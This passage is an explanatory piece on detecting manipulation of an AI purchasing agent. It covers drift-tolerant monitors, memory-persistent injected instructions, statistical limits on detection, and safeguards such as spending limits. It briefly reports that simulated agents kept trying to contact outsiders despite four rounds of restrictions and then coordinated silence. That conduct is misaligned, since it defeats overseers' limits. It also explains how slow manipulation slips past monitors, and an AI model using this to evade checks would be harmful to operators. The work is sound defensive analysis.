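C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + z_t − a)

Here z_t is the latest value's distance from the reference mean in standard deviations, and a is an allowance for ordinary variation. The chart raises an alarm when the total C_t passes a limit.

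With a fixed reference, a CUSUM would detect the slow rise well before an ordinary chart. It would also add up every legitimate change, such as a gradual increase in the price of seals, and eventually raise a false alarm. With a moving reference, z_t averages about 0.5 during the slow rise, so if the allowance a is also 0.5, the total does not tend to grow. A lower allowance would detect this particular rise but miss a slower one, and it would let chance deviations add up to more false alarms. A moving CUSUM still has one advantage over the ordinary chart, because it adds up the small deviations that occur while a change enters the window.

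Helm and colleagues conjecture that, under suitable conditions, no monitor can both accept all legitimate learning and detect all manipulation. They have shown this trade-off for fixed and moving control charts but have not proved it for monitors in general. They also conjecture, again without proof, that for any particular course of slow corruption, someone could design a monitor that detects it.

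The conjecture is clearly true when legitimate learning and manipulation produce identical records, because a monitor that uses only those records will raise alarms equally often for both. It is harder to say how often the records are identical when the monitor can see more than answers to fixed questions. Helm and colleagues expect the trade-off to persist for monitors that can also examine tool calls, reasoning and memory, but they call this an open question. The pump firm can also consult sources outside the agent's records. If its agent pays more for seals each month, other buyers' prices would help show whether the market has risen or one seller has been manipulating the agent.

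### Updating a baseline with care

An operator can keep a fixed reference for behaviour that should not drift. In Helm and colleagues' simulation, 40 of the 50 questions had permanent answers, yet one chart covered all 50. A fixed reference for the 40 and a moving one for the other ten might have caught more of the corruption without flagging legitimate new answers, though they didn't test this. The pump firm could use a fixed reference for the share of orders in which its agent checks the certificate registry before buying, and for the share of payments that go to the account named in the order.

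Some quantities are steadier if the firm measures them differently. The price of a seal changes with the market, but the ratio of the price the agent pays to the lowest suitable offer should change much less. A seller's share of orders is harder to make steady in this way because honest competition is supposed to change it.

For quantities that have to drift, the firm can require someone to review the new data before the baseline changes. Comparing whole periods makes slow changes much easier to find. With a rise of 0.005 standard deviations per step, the average of one block of 200 steps is one standard deviation above the average of the previous block. If the steps are independent, the standard error of that difference is √(2/200) = 0.1 standard deviations, so the rise amounts to ten standard errors. The single-step chart showed almost no sign of the same rise.

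A legitimate change of the same size would stand out just as clearly, so the reviewer still has to find the cause. A replay test on some recent orders could show whether one seller's text accounts for the change. The reviewer should also compare each block with the oldest baseline that still applies. If the reviewer compares each block only with the previous one and approves any shift under half a standard deviation, ten approved updates could add up to a shift of nearly 5 standard deviations.

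Running two monitors together is another option. Helm and colleagues suggest combining a moving control chart with a moving CUSUM, because a course of corruption that escapes one need not escape the other. They haven't tested the combination, and both charts would still adapt to a slow enough change. A fixed and a moving window together would give the pump firm more information about what kind of change has occurred:

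| Fixed window | Moving window | What probably happened | What the firm could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Alarm | A sudden change | Hold payments and replay recent decisions |
| Alarm | No alarm | A gradual change, from any cause | Review the change before updating the baseline |
| No alarm | Alarm | A sudden change that ended within the original range | Replay recent decisions |
| No alarm | No alarm | No large change | Continue |

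The case in the second row will be common in any changing market. If reviewers routinely approve these changes, the fixed window will in effect become a moving one. Even a careful review can miss shifts that are too small to distinguish from ordinary variation with either window.

### Instructions that wait in memory

Manipulation can also affect an agent long after the text that caused it is gone. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies instructions that an attacker places in files the agent keeps between sessions. *MemHarmBench* (2026) tests whether an agent uses its own memory system to save malicious instructions from outside content, then acts on them in a new session after that content has been removed.

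An operator could adapt the design in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026). Its experimenters planted fabricated research papers in forum discussions, which five agents read during background activity. Each agent then had an ordinary conversation with its user and received a standard request to save what mattered. In two of the studies, the experimenters reset the session before asking for a decision on the same subject, and they didn't mention the forum, so any effect of the fabricated papers on that decision must have come through the agent's lasting memory. The pump firm could run the same test by planting a false claim about a supplier in a copy of the marketplace.

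The company Emergence AI observed a delayed effect of this kind in an experiment with 80 agents and released the results in September 2026. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) calls the simulation Emergence World 2 and counts seven worlds. Inc. Russia and Techno-Science's *These AI agents spot the trap… then fall into it anyway* count eight, with ten agents in each. According to Inc. Russia, seven worlds used a single model each and the eighth mixed several. Most ran for 16 days, but the mixed world ran for 21, and the Grok 4.3 world ended on the fourth day when its agents ran out of energy.

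The platform described in *Emergence World* (2026) lets agents carry information forward through an automatic, searchable record of events, diaries in which they summarise their experience, and notes on their relations with other agents.

Inc. Russia describes how the researchers attacked the agents in three waves between the fourth and seventh days. Agents first received a link to a malicious page from an unknown sender, then a similar message that appeared to come from another resident, and finally a message with the malicious instructions in its text. In all seven worlds that lasted long enough to face the attack, agents recognised the danger and warned others. Some still kept interacting with the material, and a few saved it in long-term memory as useful technical information. About 46 hours after the attack ended, one agent tried to open the malicious link again.

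Techno-Science points out that a check straight after the attack could have suggested that the problem was over. The case shows that an agent's memory can still be compromised after two days without visible problems. However, it was a single event in an environment built to expose weaknesses, so it can't be used to estimate how often such delays occur or how long they usually last.

The pump firm's agent makes 40 purchases a day, so with a delay of 46 hours it would make more than 70 purchases between receiving the harmful message and acting on it. All of them might look normal, and the firm might add them to its reference window. When the alarm came, a replay test that removed only the current sellers' messages would not reveal the cause. The firm would have to remove stored memories as well, which is much easier if the log records when the agent saved each one and where it came from. Once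 someone has identified a malicious address, the firm can search the agent's memory for it and block it permanently, without waiting for a change in behaviour.

In the same experiment, the researchers' own actions caused a large change in behaviour. Inc. Russia reports that agents in the Claude world decided to contact people outside the simulation and kept trying through four rounds of restrictions. When the researchers closed off contact, the agents adopted a collective vow of silence, and the messages between them fell by about 81 per cent. A message-traffic monitor would have raised an alarm, and an operator with no record of the new restriction might have spent days looking for an attacker.

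## Manipulation that stays within normal behaviour

Even if the pump firm has dealt with drift and knows exactly how its purchasing agent behaves today when nobody manipulates it, its monitor can miss a manipulator, because manipulated orders can look like normal ones. Probability theory sets a limit on how well any monitor can tell the two apart. That limit depends on what the monitor records, and better analysis of the same records can't overcome it.

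### The most that any detector can achieve

The *total variation distance* (TV) measures how much manipulated and normal sessions differ in the monitor's records. For any set of possible records, each kind of session has some probability of producing a record in that set. TV is the largest difference between these two probabilities across all such sets. It is 0 when both kinds of session produce each possible record with the same probability, and 1 when they have no possible record in common.

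Every detector raises an alarm for some set of records. Its detection rate is the probability that a manipulated session falls in that set, and its false alarm rate is the same probability for a normal session. The difference between the two rates therefore can't exceed TV:

detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ TV

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) applies this bound to detectors of AI-written text. It points out that a detector can reach the limit if it has the probabilities that a machine and a human writer would produce each text, and flags every text that the machine is more likely to produce. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) explains that better algorithms can bring a detector closer to the limit but not beyond it, because the record doesn't contain the missing information.

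Suppose a manipulator raises seller S's share of comparable orders from 20 to 22 per cent, and the monitor records only whether S won each order. For a single order, the total variation distance (TV) between normal and manipulated behaviour is 0.02, so a monitor with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent can detect the manipulation at most 7 per cent of the time.

The firm can do better by combining many orders. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL) measures how much evidence one session provides on average. It is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio across manipulated sessions, and for independent sessions it simply adds up. *Statistical Windows in Testing for the Initial Distribution* (2018) uses a result called Pinsker's inequality to turn this sum into a limit on TV for n independent sessions:

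TV over n sessions ≤ √(n × KL / 2)

For S's orders, the divergence is:

KL = 0.22 × ln(0.22 / 0.20) + 0.78 × ln(0.78 / 0.80) ≈ 0.00122

If the firm wants a detection rate of 95 per cent and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, the gap between them is 0.9, so it needs at least:

n ≥ 2 × 0.9² / 0.00122 ≈ 1,330 comparable orders

A monitor that records only S's wins cannot reach a gap of 0.9 with fewer than 1,330 orders. With exactly 1,330, the best possible test reaches a gap of only about 0.63, and it needs about 4,500 to reach 0.9. If the firm's agent places four comparable orders a day, collecting 4,500 takes just over three years. The calculation also assumes that the firm knows the 20 per cent exactly.

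Detection is still possible when the TV for one session is small. If two sources differ at all, TV approaches 1 as independent samples accumulate. Chakraborty and colleagues made this argument against earlier claims that nobody could reliably detect AI-written text once it became similar enough to human writing. According to them, the number of samples needed is proportional to 1/TV², where TV is the distance for one sample. This fits S's case, in which halving the shift roughly quadruples the number of orders needed.

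Some manipulations with the same TV are much easier to detect. Suppose that in 2 per cent of its sessions, a manipulated agent pays an account that appears in no order, and that a normal agent never does this. The TV per session is again 0.02, but there is a 90 per cent chance of seeing at least one such payment in 114 sessions, and flagging these payments causes no false alarms.

These calculations assume a single, known kind of manipulation. Schnell warns that a detector's success in separating one pair of sources shows little about untested pairs. Defences tested only on fixed attacks generally do worse against attackers who adapt.

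### Small gains that add up, and single costly orders

A small shift limits what a manipulator gains from each order, but not necessarily what it gains in total. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a textbook on repeated choices between options with unknown payoffs, analyses a procedure that tries each option in turn and drops one once the evidence shows it is worse. If an option is worse by an amount Δ each time, the procedure may need a number of tries proportional to 1/Δ² to find out. The total loss is the number of tries times the loss per try, so it can grow as 1/Δ. (Both figures leave out a factor that grows slowly with the total number of rounds.)

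If S's share of orders jumped from 20 to 38 per cent, the firm could detect the change with the same reliability after about 66 orders, by which time S would have gained about 12 extra orders. If the share rose only to 22 per cent, the firm would need 4,500 orders to detect the change, and S would gain about 90 extra orders in that time.

The possible loss is still limited if the firm keeps checking. For a fixed number of rounds T, the textbook's limit on the total loss grows roughly with √T, so quadrupling the rounds roughly doubles the limit. The firm would get similar protection only if it kept accumulating evidence and comparing it with the same reference. Much of that protection would be lost with a moving window, which discards old orders.

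TV also measures differences in probability, not in money. Suppose the firm buys a $20,000 motor a few times a year, and a seller with a false certificate wins one of these orders. The part, price and seller are all usual, so the order looks normal, yet the firm could lose more on it than on hundreds of overpriced seals.

The earlier rule for alarms also applies to such orders. A check that costs $15 and could prevent a $20,000 loss is worthwhile if the probability of manipulation exceeds 0.075 per cent. If sellers manipulate one purchase in 1,000, the firm should check every order of this size, even without an alarm from the monitor.

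### When the baseline already contains a bias

A seller may win orders by exploiting a weakness that the agent has always had, such as its preference for the first proposal it receives. Because this weakness is part of the agent's normal behaviour, the agent does not depart from its baseline when the seller exploits it.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, measured several such weaknesses in a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. For each product category, they created 500 versions of the page, randomly assigning positions and labels and randomly changing prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. Because they placed the products at random, a product's position did not depend on its quality.

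All three models in this test favoured the top row, but they preferred different columns. Among identical products, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the one in the bottom right corner 4.5 per cent of the time, and would have chosen it about five times as often had it been in the middle of the top row. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product up a row offset roughly a doubling of its price. An "Overall Pick" label raised a product's chance of selection from 10 per cent to between 20 and 43 per cent, depending on the model.

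Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. The bias also remained when they received a plain ranked list of product data, which is closer than a web page to how the pump firm's agent searches. These models date from 2025, and an update to one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, moved its preference from the bottom row to the top.

Even honest changes to a product description can alter an agent's choices. Allouah and colleagues had a language model rewrite one seller's description in each category to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features. The seller's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. The gains were large in a quarter of the product-model combinations, reaching up to 23.6 points, but the change was not statistically significant in the rest.

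The text may still have had an effect in those cases. Each comparison used 200 trials before the change and 200 after it. If the trials were independent, a product with a 20 per cent share would have to gain or lose about eight points for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. A rise from 20 to 22 per cent would usually have gone unnoticed, even in this controlled test.

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) uses a simulation to show that platforms can benefit from the same biases. Six sellers decide how much to pay for a better position and how heavily to optimise their descriptions. The platform decides how much these payments count in its ranking. Both sides learn by trial and error which choices earn them more, and they do not communicate with each other. The buyer is a formula that weighs quality and price, then adds bonuses for position, labels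 and persuasive descriptions.

Affonso measured *consumer surplus*, here the quality of the chosen product minus its price:

| Who learns from results | Change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| Platform only | −27.0% |
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
| Platform and sellers | −37.1% |

Buyers gained when only the sellers learned, because better sellers had higher profits to spend on their descriptions and the platform still ranked by quality. Once the platform also learned, low-quality sellers could buy the positions the agent favoured. The loss was still 29.4 per cent with only the position bias switched on.

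The size of the loss depends on Affonso's assumptions. Affonso based the bonuses on published measurements of language models, including those from the mock shop. But the top position adds 1.30 to a product's score, while differences in quality and price together account for only about 0.15. An agent that gave quality more weight would lose less.

The buyer's formula stayed the same throughout the simulation, so a firm that tested its agent on a fixed set of offers would have found no change. Records of the agent's actual purchases would have revealed a change, because the lowest-quality seller's share of sales rose from 5.5 to 18.6 per cent when the platform let payments influence its ranking. A firm that began keeping records after this rise would have treated 18.6 per cent as normal.

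Not all of this is manipulation. A platform that openly sells positions deceives nobody, although the buyer may still pay too much. The firm can reduce the effect by collecting offers until a deadline and having ordinary software shuffle them before the agent reads them. The agent would still favour certain positions, but no seller could count on getting one. This safeguard needs no baseline, but it adds a delay and can't restore a seller that the marketplace left out of the search results.

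### When the reference data already contain manipulation

If S was already manipulating the agent when the firm started keeping records, the baseline describes manipulated behaviour. It may be accurate and up to date, but it is the wrong standard for the monitor to compare against.

*From Noise to Signal* (2026) describes a similar problem in network security. A detector that learns from past activity can come to classify automated programs that run constantly and quietly as statistically normal, although no human user would behave that way. A rule about what behaviour is plausible could still catch them, because it doesn't depend on what was common in the data.

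Partial contamination also weakens a monitor. If a share c of the reference sessions contains the same manipulation as the new sessions, the monitor compares manipulated behaviour with a mixture that already includes it:

apparent TV = (1 − c) × true TV

Suppose S's manipulation affected half of the reference period. The baseline share would be 21 per cent instead of 20, so the firm would have to distinguish 21 from 22 per cent. This would take about 18,000 orders instead of 4,500. If the manipulation covered the whole period, the apparent TV would be zero and no number of orders would reveal the manipulation.

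The monitor might raise an alarm when the manipulation stops, since S's share would then fall below the baseline. So the firm should not assume that the agent's behaviour before a change was free of manipulation. It can also build part of its baseline from staged purchases in which the agent sees no text from sellers.

### When the record leaves out the harmful detail

A manipulated order can follow the usual steps, at the usual price, and still include a shorter warranty or a cheaper grade of rubber. If the monitor doesn't record the warranty or the material, its records of honest and manipulated orders may be identical. If they are, the total variation (TV) distance between them is zero, however large the loss.

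In a related argument about agents in general, Chu divides an agent into layers, such as its memory and its tools, and argues that a defence that reads only one layer gains nothing against an attack that places its content only in another. The proof assumes that the content doesn't change the data in the layer the defence reads. That assumption can fail even when the attacker places the content only in another layer, because a false entry in an agent's memory can change its later tool calls. A behavioural monitor is designed to detect such effects, so it is powerless only if both the content and its effects are missing from its records.

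Both can be missing in practice. Leong's detector for poisoned memories, for instance, missed every attack in which software inserted the false memory without a tool call. For attacks that work through memory, Chu recommends checking what the agent saves and reads across sessions.

### Replies to the limit

The firm can respond by collecting better evidence or by limiting what a manipulated order can cost. Only richer records depend on a baseline:

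| Safeguard | Needs a baseline? | Bias already in the baseline | Contaminated reference data | Harm in an unrecorded detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer records | Yes | Little help | Little help | Helps if the firm adds the right detail |
| Control orders without sellers' text | No | Helps if the text triggers the bias | Helps | Helps only if the choice of seller changes |
| Independent price quotes | No | Help if the price is too high | Help if the price is too high | Help only with price |
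| Spending and permission limits | No | Limit the loss | Limit the loss | Limit the loss |
| Delayed settlement | No | Little help | Helps if the fault shows before payment | Helps if the fault shows before payment |

Recording more of the agent's behaviour can reduce the number of orders needed to detect manipulation. Suppose the manipulation raises S's share from 20 to 22 per cent and also lowers the share of orders in which the agent checks the certificate registry from 90 to 85 per cent. The change in registry checks has a KL divergence of about 0.0122, ten times that of the change in S's wins. If the two signals are independent, recording both reduces the minimum number of orders from 1,330 to about 120.

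Extra information can't make the best possible detector worse, as Schnell notes, but it may not improve it. A real detector also has more to learn from the same number of orders, and the firm has to store more text, some of which may be confidential.

The agent can also get new evidence by asking questions. Schnell contrasts a detector that reads a finished essay with an interrogator who chooses each question based on the previous answers. The interrogator can do at least as well as someone with a fixed list of questions. The purchasing agent could ask S for its certificate number and look it up, then ask about anything that doesn't match. But every answer gives S another chance to influence the agent.

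A marketplace could hide sellers' free text from randomly chosen buyers, and the firm can hide it from its own agent in randomly chosen live orders. The agent then sees only structured facts such as part number, price and delivery date, and these orders serve as a continuing control group. Drift affects both groups equally, so it doesn't distort the comparison. Past manipulation doesn't distort it either, as long as it hasn't left anything in the agent's memory.

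The design resembles the experiments of Allouah and colleagues, who compared choices before and after changing only a description. A live control group needs far more orders than a comparison with a known share, because the firm must estimate S's share both with and without the text. The table gives the approximate number of orders needed for a detection rate of 95 per cent and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent.

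| S's share without → with its text | Share without text already known | Text hidden in half of orders | Text hidden in a tenth of orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% → 38% | 66 | 240 | 610 |
| 20% → 22% | 4,500 | 18,000 | 48,000 |

A control group can help a firm of this size detect large effects, but not the two-point shift. A marketplace or a group of buyers that pooled results could detect smaller effects. Hiding the text also removes true information, so some control orders will turn out worse. The firm could leave urgent and expensive orders out of the test, but the results would then apply only to other kinds of order. As with a replay test, a difference between the groups doesn't show whether S's text is true.

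Before paying, the firm can get an independent quote for the same part from a supplier outside the marketplace. It can then judge whether the price is reasonable without knowing how its agent usually behaves. The case for this safeguard rests mainly on reasoning, but experiments show that agents can overlook a better price. When Allouah and colleagues made one of a set of otherwise identical products 1 per cent cheaper, GPT-4o failed to choose it more than a quarter of the time. GPT-4.1 failed about 9 per cent of the time when the price difference was small.

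Ordinary software can compare prices without this weakness, if the parts are equivalent. Quotes take time to collect, and they are less useful if the outside supplier has links to the seller or if few companies make the part. Comparing quotes also can't detect a false certificate on a fairly priced seal.

**Spending and permission limits.** Chu lists two relevant defences for agents that use tools. *Least privilege* gives the agent only the permissions its task needs, and *action confirmation* requires someone to approve certain actions first. The pump firm could let its agent pay only approved accounts and require an employee's approval for any order above $500. It would also need a monthly limit on the total paid to each seller, because losses on orders of $500 or less can add up. With a monthly limit of $2,000, manipulation by one seller that goes unnoticed for three months can affect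 at most $6,000 of spending.

The payment software has to enforce these limits, since a manipulated agent might ignore an instruction to respect them. Past orders can help the firm choose sensible amounts, but the limits work even if those orders were manipulated. The limits do sometimes delay legitimate orders.

Human approval only partly solves the problem. When consumers in Affonso's simulation overrode half of the agent's choices, they still lost 15.1 per cent of their surplus. An employee who sees only the agent's summary of the offers may also approve a manipulated order, so the approval screen should show the seller's original offer and any independent quote.

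**Delayed settlement.** The firm can hold the payment until it has received and inspected the goods. The inspection could find a fault that no record of the agent's behaviour would reveal, such as the wrong grade of rubber. This argument again rests mostly on reasoning, but the deposits in Lei and colleagues' simulated market give it some support, since sellers cheated less when a buyer's challenge could cost them money.

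Honest sellers have to wait for their money and may raise their prices or refuse the terms. The inspection also has to be able to find the fault. A seal that fails after six months will pass a check on delivery, and holding every payment for six months would probably drive most suppliers away.
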